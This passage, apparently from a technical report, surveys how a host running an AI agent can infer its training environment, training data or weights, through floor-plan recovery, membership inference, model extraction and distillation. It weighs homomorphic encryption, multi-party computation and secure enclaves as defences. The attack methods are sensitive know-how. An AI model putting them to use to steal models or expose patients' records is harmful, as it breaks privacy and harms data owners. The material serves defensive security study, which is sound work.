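Pan and colleagues tried to recover 20 floor plans of 7 × 7 cells, each from an agent trained on that plan alone. The agents sensed the distance to the nearest obstacle in eight directions. The attack is a *genetic algorithm*, a search that improves a collection of guesses by selection and recombination:

1. Generate random floor plans that obey some basic rules of architecture.
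2. Train a new policy on each plan, and count the states in which it acts like the target agent.
3. Keep the plans with the highest counts. Make new ones by combining sections of two good plans and flipping each cell between wall and open floor with a probability of 5%.
4. Repeat for many generations. Run the whole search eight times from different starting points, and take the plan with the highest count.

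They compared this attack with two simpler searches that had slightly more time. The figures are the average share of cells that each search correctly labelled as wall or open floor.

| Search method | Agent returns one action | Agent returns probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Random plans, keeping the best | 61.31% | 68.55% |
| Search by reinforcement learning | 81.63% | 71.42% |
| Genetic algorithm | 89.55% | 95.83% |

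The agents in the last column learned by *policy gradient*, a method that adjusts the probabilities of actions directly. A recovery rate of 95.83% means about two wrong cells out of 49. But the measure also counts open cells, so guessing that there are no walls would score well on a mostly open floor. The maps were tiny, and each agent had only one to memorise.

The attacker needed to know in advance the possible states, the available actions, the distribution of starting positions and the reward function. It also knew where the outer walls were, that inner walls were one cell thick, that every open cell was reachable and that a step moved the robot by at most one cell. A host would have much of this information because it feeds in the sensor readings and carries out the actions, and it could guess the reward from the robot's purpose. The attack never reads the weights, so encrypting them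 would not stop a host that still sees the actions.

### Choosing among candidate environments

An attacker who has a shortlist of possible environments can use comparison models, as in property inference. Pan and colleagues trained policies in each candidate environment, ran every policy in all the candidates, and recorded the mean and variance of its total reward in each. With six candidates, this gives 12 numbers per policy. They trained a simple classifier to identify a policy's training environment from these numbers, then applied it to new policies.

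| Simulated task | What varied | Candidates | Correct | Random guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-legged hopper | Body, joints or strength | 6 | 81.3% | 16.7% |
| Two-legged runner | Body, joints or strength | 6 | 82.3% | 16.7% |
| Two-legged walker | Angular speed of the body | 9 | 88.9% | 11.1% |
| Racing car | Friction of the road and its edges | 5 | 94.3% | 20.0% |

Picking the environment where the policy does best would be less reliable than comparing its results across all the candidates. A car trained on normal roads did equally well on normal, rough and very rough ones, but its results across all five surfaces still revealed which one it was trained on. A competitor could use the friction to infer the road material or the weather during training. The classifier always picks one of its candidate environments, so it is wrong whenever the true one is not among them.

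### Agents that can pursue many goals

Each navigation agent had one fixed goal. A robot that takes instructions can reveal more, because the host chooses the goals. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that if an agent is good enough at achieving goals in sequence, its policy alone determines the transition probabilities of its environment to within a known error:

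|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)))

Here *P* is a true transition probability, *P̂* is the estimate, and *n* is the longest sequence of goals the agent can handle. The failure rate δ measures how far the agent falls short of the best possible one. If the agent is perfect (δ = 0), *P* = 0.5 and *n* = 51, the error is at most 0.1.

The proof gives the agent a choice between two goals that it cannot both achieve, so that its first action shows which one it is pursuing. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu et al., 2026) uses a simple version. Suppose a door in the hospital opens on a fraction *P* of attempts. The host asks the robot to make the door open either exactly *r* times in *n* attempts or exactly *r* + 1 times. A perfect planner chooses the lower number when *P* is below (*r* + 1)/(*n* + 1). If *n* = 9 and the robot prefers seven openings to both six and eight, the host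 can infer, without ever seeing the door, that *P* lies between 0.7 and 0.8.

The theorem assumes a finite, unchanging environment that the agent observes fully. It also covers only agents that plan ahead. Richens and colleagues proved that a policy that is optimal only for immediate results need not reveal anything about these probabilities. In their experiments, however, the method recovered the dynamics of a random 20-state environment with a low average error, even though every agent failed completely at some goals.

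Lu and colleagues are more cautious about real agents, which are good at some tasks and bad at others. They show that a host can recover only the transitions the agent has mastered. Their test for identifying these transitions requires the true probability, so it suits an originator checking its own agent. A host could estimate a probability for every door in the building but would not know which estimates to trust.

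### Recorded trajectories and robot demonstrations

Many agents learn partly or wholly from recordings. In *offline* reinforcement learning, a person or another program first collects *trajectories* (sequences of states, actions and rewards), and the agent trains on them without acting itself. Whoever runs the host can try to determine whether a particular trajectory was in the training data.

In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Temporally Correlated Data in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Gomrokchi, Amin and colleagues (2021) trained a classifier to recognise whether an agent had trained on a given recorded trajectory. They trained it on pairs of action sequences with the same starting state, one from a recorded trajectory and one from a trained agent. On three simulated walking and running tasks, its accuracy exceeded 84% for single trajectories and 97% for groups of trajectories.

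When Gomrokchi and colleagues shuffled the steps in the classifier's training examples, its accuracy fell significantly, so the order of the steps mattered. Offline training usually shuffles individual steps to break the link between neighbours, yet the finished agents still reproduced patterns that ran through whole trajectories. Longer trajectories were easier to identify. However, the experiments generously assumed that the attacker could use the originator's data-collection program and training method to build comparison agents.

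Recent work on robots reports even stronger results. A *vision-language-action model* takes a camera image and an instruction and returns a movement. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Membership Inference Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, fine-tuned such models on about 200 demonstrations from each of four sets of simulated tasks and held back a similar number. One attack gives the model a recorded image and instruction and measures how close the model's movement is to the recorded one. Its average AUC against the model OpenVLA was 0.92 on single moments and 1.00 on whole demonstrations. Against another model, π₀-fast, both averages were 0.97.

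Another attack works without the recorded movements, by feeding the model a demonstration's images in order and measuring how smoothly the model moves. A model may move more steadily when it reproduces a demonstration it was trained on. This attack identified about 97% of OpenVLA's training demonstrations, with no false alarms among 100 demonstrations outside the training data in each set. It was much weaker on π₀-fast, with an average AUC of 0.61.

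Many passes over a small dataset help the attacker here too, and so does the small number of values in each movement. The leak also appears early in fine-tuning. The attack's AUC against OpenVLA on single moments rose from 0.50 before fine-tuning to 0.80 after 1,000 steps, when the robot succeeded at 60% of its tasks, and to 0.91 after 3,000 steps. Stopping fine-tuning early enough to protect the demonstrations would therefore make the robot worse.

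Adding noise to the movements or rounding them reduced the leak but also sharply reduced task success. Peng and colleagues' best compromise was to switch off random parts of the network while it ran, which lowered the AUC to 0.72 with 67.2% of tasks successful. A white-box host could switch those parts back on.

*Fine-Tuning Robot Policies While Maintaining User Privacy* (2025) points out that anyone with access to a policy tuned for one user can also infer that user's preferences from it. The paper favours a shared policy that takes the user's information as a separate input.

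### Language models trained on tasks

For a language model trained by reinforcement learning, the environment can be a set of tasks with a program that checks the answers. In *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) test whether a given task was in that set. They run the trained model and the version from before this training several times each on the task, then compare their success rates and word probabilities. The AUC was around 0.8 for mathematics and 0.7 for using software tools. The method needs the earlier version and word probabilities from both, and it works poorly on tasks that the earlier version could already solve.

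Medical data gave a stronger signal in a related kind of training, in which a student model writes its own answers and learns from a teacher's assessment of them. *Leaky Students* (2026) reports that one attack's AUC on a small medical model rose from 0.740 to 0.949 when the attack examined the student's own answers instead of a reference answer. The attack required comparison models trained in the same way, and without them most attacks did little better than guessing.

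An attacker can also make an approximate copy of the whole set of tasks. Barbero and colleagues trained a model by reinforcement learning on 57,000 mathematics questions, then had it generate 100,000 samples. They filtered these samples, trained the original base model on 57,000 of them, and got comparable results on four mathematics tests.

Evidence on language-model agents trained in simulated workplaces is still limited. These experiments identify or imitate individual tasks, mostly in mathematics. None recovers the layout, staff or rules of a simulated hospital from an agent trained there.

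### Training across many environments

The obvious defence is to train the robot in many buildings, so that it learns to navigate instead of memorising one floor plan. Pan and colleagues suggested that this would make their floor-plan attack almost impossible, but did not test it.

This is consistent with the theorem of Richens and colleagues, which implies that more capable agents reveal more, because the theorem concerns agents that can achieve many *goals* in one environment. A robot that can go anywhere in one hospital has to know that hospital well. But a robot trained in 1,000 buildings can read the current layout from its sensors, so anyone who asked about its plans would mostly learn about the building it is in, which the host already knows.

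The best available evidence comes from *Reinforcement Unlearning* (Ye, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), which trained agents on 20 maps. An agent retrained without one of the maps performed almost as well on that map as before. Good performance on a map is therefore weak evidence that the agent trained on it, which supports the defence. However, this result does not rule out smaller differences in behaviour that a comparison attack could detect.

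As a check on their own method, Ye and colleagues also ran a genetic search like the one in the 2019 study and recovered 50% of one 5 × 5 map. If each cell was either open or blocked, random guessing would do as well on average. The result can't be compared directly with the 95.83% because the experiments used different maps, agents and measures.

The same paper proposes making the agent forget a map by training it to do badly there. After this training, the search recovered only 20% of the map. This looks doubtful as protection against a host, because a host with a few candidate floor plans could try them all and find the one the agent navigates badly. Forgetting can also be dangerous, as it tripled collisions in a simulated aircraft landing.

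Variety in earlier training does not protect data that the originator adds later. OpenVLA was already a general robot model before fine-tuning, yet fine-tuning it on about 200 demonstrations left each one easy to identify. To benefit from variety, the originator has to keep the training data varied until the end and avoid a final round on data from the private building alone.

The drawback depends on where the robot will work. If the hospital sells the software to other hospitals, it has to pay for more simulated buildings and longer training, but the buyers want a robot that can handle unfamiliar corridors anyway. If a contractor's server runs the robot in the hospital's own building, the robot will take worse routes without private knowledge such as which lift is slow and which door sticks. The hospital could supply a map at run time instead, but a white-box host could then read the map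 directly.

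## Encrypting the agent

Many of the attacks described so far begin with the host reading the weights. The originator can encrypt the weights, but how much this helps depends on whether the host must decrypt them to run the agent.

### Encryption in storage and transit

Companies routinely encrypt a model's files on disk and in transit. This protects the weights from someone who steals the disk or intercepts the transfer, but not from the host. An ordinary machine holds the decrypted weights in memory while the agent runs, so keeping them from the host requires another protection. *Amulet* (2025) presents a system in which a device downloads an encrypted model and the decryption key goes straight into a secure enclave.

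Some of the encryption now used for data in transit may also need replacing. In a joint statement in December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI reported that their researchers had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not say which schemes are weak, and they see no immediate threat to the public. The newer *post-quantum* standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, are unaffected. An outsider could record a transfer of weights today and decrypt it once an attack becomes practical, so originators have a reason to adopt the newer standards now.

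### Computing with encrypted weights

Homomorphic encryption removes the need to decrypt the weights. Here is a toy version in which all arithmetic is modulo 10,000. The hospital holds a secret key, *s* = 17. To encrypt the weight *w* = 4, it picks a random number *a* = 2,345 and a little noise *e* = 3, and computes

*c* = *as* + 100*w* + *e* = 39,865 + 400 + 3 = 40,268, which is 268 modulo 10,000

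The insurer receives the pair (2,345, 268), multiplies both numbers by a patient's value, 5, and reduces the results modulo 10,000 to get (1,725, 1,340). The hospital decrypts this by subtracting 1,725 × 17 from 1,340, which gives 2,015 modulo 10,000. Dividing by 100 and rounding gives 20, the product of 4 and 5. Adding two encrypted pairs likewise adds the numbers inside them. The multiplication also increased the noise from 3 to 15, and if the noise passed 50, the hospital would round to the wrong answer.

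Most systems for language models use a scheme called CKKS, which handles long lists of approximate decimal numbers. At a common setting, the key is a polynomial with 65,536 coefficients, and one *ciphertext* (an encrypted message) holds up to 32,768 numbers. Suppose the insurer has to compute one layer, *y* = φ(*Wx* + *b*), where *x* is a patient's data, *W* and *b* are the hospital's weights, and φ is a nonlinear function such as ReLU:

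1. The hospital encrypts *W* and *b* and sends them with *evaluation keys*, which let the insurer perform certain operations but not decrypt anything.
2. The insurer multiplies the encrypted weights by *x* and adds up the products. It now holds an encryption of *Wx* + *b*.
3. The insurer applies a polynomial that approximates φ, because the scheme can only add, multiply and rearrange numbers.
4. Each multiplication uses up part of a limited allowance. When the allowance runs low, the insurer *bootstraps* the ciphertext, which restores the allowance without decrypting the contents.
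5. After the last layer, the insurer sends the encrypted result to the hospital, which decrypts it.

The insurer learns the size and design of the network, but not its weights or intermediate values. It should learn nothing more from timing, because the sequence of operations does not depend on the encrypted numbers.

Nearly all recent systems reverse these roles. In *Cerium* (2025) and most similar work, the user encrypts the prompt and keeps the key, while the server computes with unencrypted weights. This would protect the insurer's members if the hospital ran the server, but it does not hide the weights from whoever runs the server. *Efficient Decoding Methods for Language Models on Encrypted Data* (2025) describes both arrangements, while *FHEON* (2025) mentions encrypted weights only as a possible extension.

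Encrypting the weights takes more computation and memory. From the second layer on, both numbers in every multiplication are encrypted, which requires an extra step with an evaluation key. At the bootstrapping settings in *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a full-size ciphertext takes about 25 megabytes, so a model with 8 billion weights would need about 6 terabytes instead of the usual 16 gigabytes. The hospital could reduce this by encrypting the weights with a smaller allowance for multiplications. Even when the weights are unencrypted, they and the encrypted intermediate values soon exceed a single graphics processor's memory as prompts get longer, according to *AEGIS* (2026).

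### Splitting the calculation between two parties

*Secure multi-party computation* lets several parties calculate a result without showing one another their inputs. No one needs a decryption key. The hospital splits each weight into two random-looking *shares*. For example, it can split 4 into 9,731 and 273, which add to 4 modulo 10,000. It gives the insurer one share and keeps the other. The insurer splits each patient value *x* in the same way. Each party can then add its shares of two hidden numbers, and the two totals are shares of the sum.

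Multiplication requires messages. Beforehand, the parties obtain shares of two random numbers, *u* and *v*, and of their product *uv*. They then reveal *d* = *w* − *u* and *f* = *x* − *v*, which say nothing about *w* or *x* because *u* and *v* are random and secret. Since

*wx* = *uv* + *dv* + *fu* + *df*

each party can work out a share of *wx* from what it already has. ReLU takes further rounds of messages, because the parties have to compare a hidden number with zero. At the end, the hospital sends its share of the answer to the insurer, which adds the two shares and reads the urgency.

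Many systems use homomorphic encryption for the multiplications and shares for the nonlinear steps. In *EncFormer*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) found that their combination ran 1.9 to 3.5 times faster than homomorphic encryption alone on BERT-base, an older and much smaller language model. But these systems require both parties to stay connected throughout. In *Cachemir*, Yu, Soto and colleagues (2026) object that they also either send a great deal of data or depend on a third party that must not collude with anyone.

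### What encrypted inference costs

Forough et al. estimate that both methods make a model between 100 and 10,000 times slower or more expensive to run, but the fastest systems are improving quickly. In 2025, one encrypted run of BERT-base took 602 seconds on an A100 graphics processor, and You et al. have cut that to 24.6 seconds.

They also timed Llama 3 8B as it processed an encrypted prompt, while Yu and colleagues measured how long the same model takes to generate text. Kanpak and Unat tested the much smaller GPT-2 in *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (2026). In their system, the server also selects each new token under encryption, so the key holder can go offline until the text is finished.

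| Task | Hardware | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B reads 128 tokens | One RTX PRO 6000 | 85.3 seconds |
| Llama 3 8B reads 128 tokens | Eight RTX PRO 6000s | 21.6 seconds |
| Llama 3 8B writes one token | Graphics processor | Under 100 seconds |
| GPT-2 small writes and selects one token | One H100 | 544 seconds |

The 1,072 bootstraps, at about 0.37 seconds each, take nearly three-quarters of the 544 seconds. GPT-2 also takes 4,630 seconds to process the prompt before it generates any text.

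All these systems leave the weights unencrypted, so the hospital's times would probably be much longer. Even at 100 seconds per token, a 200-token answer takes more than five hours. A triage agent that returns only an urgency level would be faster, since it mainly has to read the nurse's note. A delay of twenty or thirty seconds might be acceptable on an advice line, but not for a robot that has to avoid a trolley.

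Encrypted inference is much faster if the key holder stays online and helps. *CipherGenome* (2026) describes a system for genetic data in which the key holder takes part in two exchanges per layer. The system processed 1,024 tokens in 5.03 seconds, compared with 1.33 seconds without encryption. However, in a similar design described in *Feasibility of Homomorphic Inference for a Genomic Foundation Model* (2026), the key holder sees every value that enters a nonlinear step. If the hospital held the key in such a system, it would learn a lot about the insurer's members.

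### Whether recent results weaken the encryption

In the toy example, the insurer could try all 10,000 possible keys. CKKS relies on a much harder version of the same puzzle, *ring learning with errors* (Ring-LWE), in which the attacker must find a secret polynomial *s* from pairs (*a*, *as* + *e*). Bootstrapping also requires the assumption that the originator can safely publish an encryption of the secret key under itself.

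On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm, discovered with AI, that solves some versions of Ring-LWE far faster than cryptographers had thought possible. It exploits the algebraic structure that makes encryption schemes based on Ring-LWE efficient. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, gives the running time as *n*^O(log *n*) for a fixed number of polynomials of degree *n*. If the exponent were exactly log₂ *n*, doubling *n* from 65,536 would multiply the attacker's work by about 2³³. If the work grew exponentially with *n*, doubling *n* would square the work. In *Now It Can Be Told* (2026), Aaronson concludes that such problems no longer count as hard for quantum computers in theory, although the constants are apparently large enough to make the attack impractical.

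CIRG estimates that breaking even the weakest settings of the post-quantum standards this way would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. But improved versions of the attack may threaten homomorphic encryption more. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) explains that the advantage appears only at extremely large degrees, and the standards use degrees between 256 and 1,024. CKKS uses the same kind of ring at a degree of 65,536. The running time also grows exponentially with the number of polynomials, according to an update by Aaronson quoted in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (Tsai, 2026). One of the standards, ML-KEM, gains strength by adding polynomials, whereas CKKS relies on a few very large ones. CIRG made estimates only for the standards, so it is unclear how much safety margin CKKS has lost.

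Anthropic found no better attack on mainstream schemes using ordinary computers. *Provably Subexponential Algorithms for Bounded-Error LWE with Few Samples* (Lin and Vasudevan, 2026) does prove a slightly faster attack on a related problem, with a running time of 2^O(*n*/ln ln *n*). For *n* = 65,536, ln ln *n* is about 2.4, so the constants hidden by the O notation could easily cancel the gain.

Goldwasser welcomes such findings as tests that make cryptography stronger (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). She notes that schemes without the algebraic structure are unaffected. She co-founded a company that sells homomorphic encryption, but CIRG agrees with her on this point.

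None of these results lets a host decrypt weights today, but the host can keep its copy of the encrypted weights indefinitely, and the hospital cannot recall that copy or re-encrypt it more strongly. A record of a child's visit may stay sensitive for 80 years. An originator that relies on homomorphic encryption should therefore choose a large safety margin, even though that makes an already slow calculation slower.

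### Why a disconnected agent cannot keep a secret

In the late 1990s, cryptographers proposed sending out mobile agents in encrypted form. The host would run the agent without understanding it and return an encrypted result. Algesheimer, Cachin and colleagues (2001), in *Cryptographic Security for Mobile Code*, pointed out that this works only if the host learns nothing from the run. Their argument has four premises:

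1. The agent's output depends on a secret that the agent carries.
2. The agent runs without contacting anyone else.
3. The host can read the output.
4. The host can copy the agent and run it again on inputs of its choice.

The host's machine holds everything it needs to turn an input into a readable output (premises two and three), and the host can repeat the process with any other input (premise four). It can therefore compute *f*(*secret*, *x*) for any *x* it chooses, and the outputs carry information about the secret (premise one). Stronger encryption doesn't prevent this, because the host never has to break the encryption.

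For example, a shopping agent might buy a ticket if the price is no higher than a secret limit, which is a whole number of dollars from 0 to 1,023. The seller saves a snapshot of the agent and offers the ticket for $512. If the agent accepts, the limit is at least 512, and if not, it is at most 511, so either response rules out half of the 1,024 possibilities. The seller restores the snapshot and repeats this with a price in the middle of the remaining range. Since 1,024 = 2¹⁰, ten runs leave one possibility. If the limit is $700, the offers are 512, 768, 640, 704, 672, 688, 696, 700, 702 and 701. The seller then restores the snapshot once more and charges $700.

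The argument does not prove that every secret leaks completely. If an agent only checks whether a password matches a random 128-bit secret, each wrong guess rules out one possibility, and the host would need about 2¹²⁷ runs on average. The size of the leak depends on how much each answer reveals and how many answers the host can get. A trained agent gives informative answers to almost any question, so it is much closer to the shopping agent than to the password checker.

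### Four ways around the argument

An originator can avoid the conclusion by giving up one of the premises, but each option has a drawback for an agent that has to act.

**The host gets no output.** An agent that only gathers information can carry an encrypted result home, such as fares from ten airlines for its owner to choose from. But it cannot buy the last seat on the spot, and a triage agent that worked this way could not tell the nurse whether to call an ambulance. The owner's later behaviour also reveals information. An airline that sees the customer return to pay $650 learns that the customer's limit was at least $650, although it learns this once per trip rather than ten times in a second.

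**The originator stays online and decrypts.** The hospital can then count the insurer's requests and refuse suspicious ones. But the agent stops working whenever the connection fails, and the hospital sees every answer about the insurer's members. The insurer can hide an answer by adding a random number before sending it and subtracting that number afterwards, but then the hospital no longer knows what it is decrypting, and a dishonest insurer could send an encrypted weight instead. As *Cerium* notes, homomorphic encryption does not by itself guarantee that the host performed the agreed calculation, so the hospital would also need a proof of that, which would take more computation.

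Returning a decrypted CKKS result can also expose the key, because the result includes the noise. In the toy example, suppose the hospital returned the unrounded 2,015. The insurer already has the pair (1,725, 1,340), so it knows that 1,340 − 1,725*s* = 2,015 modulo 10,000, which leaves only 25 possible keys. Kanpak and Unat avoid this attack because their key holder never returns a decrypted result to the server. The hospital has to return one, so it must first add extra noise to the result.

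In the same paper, letting an online key holder select each token saved the server only 2.2% of its work and kept the key holder online for 4.72 hours to generate 16 tokens. A hospital that has to be online for every answer might prefer to run the agent itself. Encryption is then worth the trouble only if the insurer refuses to let its members' data leave its server.

**A third party joins each run.** In the solution that Algesheimer and colleagues proposed, the originator turns the program into an *encrypted circuit*, in which every wire has one random key that stands for 0 and another for 1. To evaluate the circuit, the host needs one key for each bit of its input. The originator locks both keys for every input bit so that only the third party, an independent service, can open them. For each bit, the service opens the key that the host requests and never opens the other. The host can therefore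 run the circuit on only one input, and the service learns nothing about the program.

The host and the service must not collude, because with both sets of keys the host could try every input. The agent also needs a connection, and every run needs a new circuit. The circuit is tiny for a shopping agent's price comparison, but a model with 8 billion weights performs about 8 billion multiplications per token. At roughly 100 encrypted gates per multiplication and 32 bytes per gate, the originator would have to supply about 25 terabytes for every token.

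**Hardware can limit the agent to one run.** If a chip destroys the agent's key after one purchase, the seller can make only one offer and can't search for the agent's price limit. The agent can act offline, but the originator has to trust the chip and its maker. A triage agent has to answer thousands of legitimate questions, so the hardware would have to enforce a quota instead, and a dishonest host could use that quota for an attack. The protection also depends on how reliably the secure enclave counts runs.

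### What perfect obfuscation would leave

With *program obfuscation*, the originator scrambles the program so that anyone can run it and read its output, but cannot learn how it works. Ideally, the scrambled program would reveal only its outputs for the inputs someone tries. Barak and colleagues proved in 2001 that no method can achieve this for every program. Cryptographers have since constructed a weaker form. If two programs are equally long and behave identically, it makes it impossible to tell which one was scrambled. This form is still far too slow for a neural network.

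Even ideal obfuscation would not satisfy the hospital, because the insurer could still query the agent without limit and use its outputs to train an imitation.

For simple models the imitation can be exact. Suppose the triage agent computes the probability *p* that a patient is urgent by logistic regression on 200 fields. Then

log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*₂₀₀*x*₂₀₀ + *b*

Each query gives one linear equation in 201 unknowns, so 201 well-chosen queries reveal every weight. In 2016, Tramèr and colleagues demonstrated such attacks on linear models, decision trees and small neural networks, as *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) recounts.

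Large models are harder to copy exactly, but their outputs still expose part of the calculation. A language model's last layer multiplies a few thousand internal numbers by a weight matrix to produce a score for every token in a vocabulary of perhaps 100,000. All possible score lists therefore lie in a space of a few thousand dimensions. With enough lists, an attacker can find that space and, from it, the last layer's weights up to a change of coordinates. Researchers did this to commercial models in 2024, according to *DistillGuard* (2026), but did not recover the rest of the weights.

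An attacker can copy a model's behaviour instead of its weights by sending it many questions and training another model on the answers. *JudgeStealer* (2026) describes an attack that used this method to transfer ChatGPT-3.5's skill at a chosen task to a much smaller model. *DistillGuard* cites copies of BERT-based classifiers that performed almost as well as the originals, and *Let Them Steal* (2026) cites an imitation that beat its original on some tests. Companies now treat this copying as a practical threat, and *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) cites reports from the same year by Anthropic and OpenAI on the unauthorised copying of their models' abilities.

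Most of this evidence is about copying an agent's performance on a chosen task, which is all that a competitor of the hospital would need. The evidence is weaker for copying all of the original's skills. For instance, Barbero and colleagues' imitation of OLMo 2 was much worse than the original at following precise instructions.

A copy does not necessarily expose patients. Its weights come from the agent's answers and what the insurer already knew, so they cannot contain any information about the hospital's records beyond what those two sources provide. But the copy may make an attack easier, because the insurer can calculate gradients on it and use them to design better questions for the original.

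Developers who serve their own models can look for copying as it happens. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks in Large Language Model* (2026) notes that an attacker must send many queries that each look harmless, so evidence of an attack accumulates only over a series of requests. An originator whose agent runs offline on the insurer's server never sees those requests.

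### Which leaks encryption stops

If the weights stay encrypted and the key stays with the originator, the host cannot run any attack that requires reading the weights. Encryption therefore prevents reconstruction from the margin equation, the ImpMIA membership test and the WARP estimate of the training mix. It also hides information that an adapter stored but would never output, such as the fraction of a secret number it retained from a single training example.

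Encrypting the agent does not stop attacks that need only its outputs. The host can still ask the agent to complete a nurse's note, use the label it returns for a record to test whether that record was in the training data, or look for signs of walls in a robot's route. *Efficient Decoding Methods for Language Models on Encrypted Data* states that model extraction and membership inference require a separate defence, such as differential privacy. *Cerium* leaves model stealing out of its threat model because the user receives the outputs.

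Encrypted inference is slow, which limits such attacks for now. At 100 tokens per patient and 100 seconds per token, generating 500 invented patients to estimate the share of women would take 58 days on one graphics processor. But honest users face the same delay, and it shrinks as systems get faster and the host adds processors.

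## Running the agent in a secure enclave

In a secure enclave, the agent computes with decrypted weights on the host's machine, so it can run at close to normal speed. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory with a key that never leaves the chip, and it blocks all other software, including the operating system, from reading the contents. The originator has to trust the chip, even though the host possesses it, because an agent that works alone and gives readable answers can't keep a secret without some trusted element. Wang and Oswald (2024) note in *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* that an enclave's security depends on the manufacturer and is hard to prove rigorously.

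Intel's first enclaves, called SGX, protected single programs. Intel is phasing out SGX in favour of TDX, according to *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* (Tom's Hardware). TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP each protect a whole virtual machine. NVIDIA's recent data-centre GPUs extend the protection to the graphics processor, which performs most of a large model's computation.

### A protected run from start to finish

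Suppose the hospital sends the insurer an encrypted file of weights and the software to run them. The insurer starts a protected virtual machine from that software, and the processor computes a *measurement*, a hash of everything it loaded. Changing one line of code would change the measurement. The GPU starts in its own protected mode. At this stage the insurer can see the program, the size of the encrypted file, and how much memory and how many processors the agent uses.

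The hospital then checks that the machine is genuine. The processor signs a report containing the measurement, using a key that a chain of certificates links to the chip's maker. *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) describes the matching check on the GPU. The verifier sends a random number, and the GPU returns a signed report that includes it, so an old report will not pass. The verifier also asks NVIDIA whether it has revoked any of the certificates, and compares the measurements of the GPU's firmware with published values. The insurer can read or block these messages, but they contain no secrets.

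If both reports pass, the hospital's key service sends the decryption key for the weights. The connection has to end inside the enclave, so the enclave puts its own public key in the signed report, and the insurer sees only an encrypted message. The key service has to be reachable for this step, but afterwards the agent can work offline until someone restarts it.

The enclave now decrypts the weights and passes them to the GPU over another encrypted link. Without that encryption, the link alone could expose the model. *CloakLM* (2026) cites Hermes, an attack that recorded the traffic between processor and GPU and used it to reconstruct a neural network exactly. On NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs, the encryption also covers the GPU's memory and the links between GPUs (Asad and Grunseid, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, 2026). The older H100 encrypts neither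 (*Confidential LLM Inference*, 2025). While the agent runs, the insurer can still see the size and timing of the encrypted messages, and the machine's power use.

The enclave returns the patient's urgency to the insurer in readable form, whereas in the encrypted schemes the key holder has to decrypt every answer. The hospital never sees the members' complaints. The insurer can inspect the program and cut its network connection to guard against the agent secretly sending the complaints to the hospital. Forough and colleagues note that tools the agent uses, such as a search service, usually run outside the enclave. A host that runs the search service can read whatever the agent sends to it.

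### What attestation does not prove

Attestation identifies the code in the enclave but does not show that the code is safe. Schambach and colleagues give the example of Kubernetes, a common system for managing programs across many servers. Its administrator can open a command line inside a protected virtual machine and read the data there, even when the hardware works as designed. In the triage example, that administrator might work for the insurer. *ENCLAVEX* therefore releases keys to one measured application instead of the whole virtual machine, and disables the functions that copy its memory. The hospital could also supply software with no remote login and check the measurement to confirm that the insurer is running it unchanged.

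Attestation also doesn't show where the machine is. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on connections that combine attestation with ordinary internet encryption. An attacker could let the client verify a legitimate server and then divert the connection to a compromised machine. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented the diversion. The flaw affected products including Meta's system for private AI processing in WhatsApp. In the triage example, the key service is the client, so it could check one machine and send the key to another.

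Attestation helps the hospital enforce security updates. An untrusted host has little reason to install a patch that locks it out, but the signed report includes the processor's firmware version. AMD publishes the lowest version that contains each fix, for example in *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration*, and the hospital can refuse to send the key to any machine running an older version. This doesn't help if the insurer has already used the flaw to copy the weights.

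### The cost in speed

Asad and Grunseid, who work at Confidential.ai, ran the same workloads on one server with protection on and off. Schambach and colleagues made a similar comparison on an H200, an older GPU.

| Workload | Hardware | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|
| Generating text, tuned software | One B200 | Under 1% |
| Generating text, tuned software, 229-billion-weight model | Four B200s | About 1.5% |
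| The same model | Eight B200s | About 3% |
| Generating text, standard software | One B200 | 35–39% |
| Training | Eight B200s | 10–13% |
| Generating text with Llama 3.1 8B | One H200 | 35–63% |

Most of the avoidable slowdown comes from sending commands to the GPU. The processor has to encrypt each command, which adds about 12 microseconds. In a test program that sent about 181 commands for each step of text generation, protection increased the time per step from 2.6 to 6.4 milliseconds. When the program recorded the whole sequence once and replayed it with a single command, the time rose only from 2.50 to 2.59 milliseconds. Protection also slows systems with several GPUs, because the GPUs have to encrypt the data they exchange, and this slowdown is harder to avoid. On the H200, the slowdown was smallest when the server handled many requests at once.

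Asad and Grunseid did not measure attestation or start-up time, and they assumed the hardware was secure. But even the worst of these performance losses is tiny compared with that of homomorphic encryption.

### What the insurer can still learn by asking

Even if an enclave protects the agent perfectly, the insurer can still ask it questions and use the answers to extract text from the training data, test whether a particular record was in it, or estimate facts about the whole dataset. But the enclave stops the insurer from changing the program, so the hospital can build in rules that the insurer cannot remove. The hospital could make the agent return only an urgency level, accept only complete patient records, or refuse to write free text. It could also include an output filter along with the notes that the filter protects, because the enclave would keep the insurer from reading them.

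Random noise is also more useful in an enclave, because the host can no longer average it away by rerunning one query. The enclave can calculate the noise from a secret key and the query, so the same query always gets the same noise. The insurer would have to vary the patient's details slightly and average the answers, which is less precise because the true answer may change too.

A limit on the number of queries is harder to choose. An advice line that handles 2,000 calls a day needs at least 2,000 queries a day, and an insurer could hide a few hundred of its own among them. That could be enough to estimate the share of female patients in the training data. A limit is more effective against attacks that need hundreds of thousands of attempts, such as extracting a document that the model has only weakly memorized.

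### Old states and reset counters

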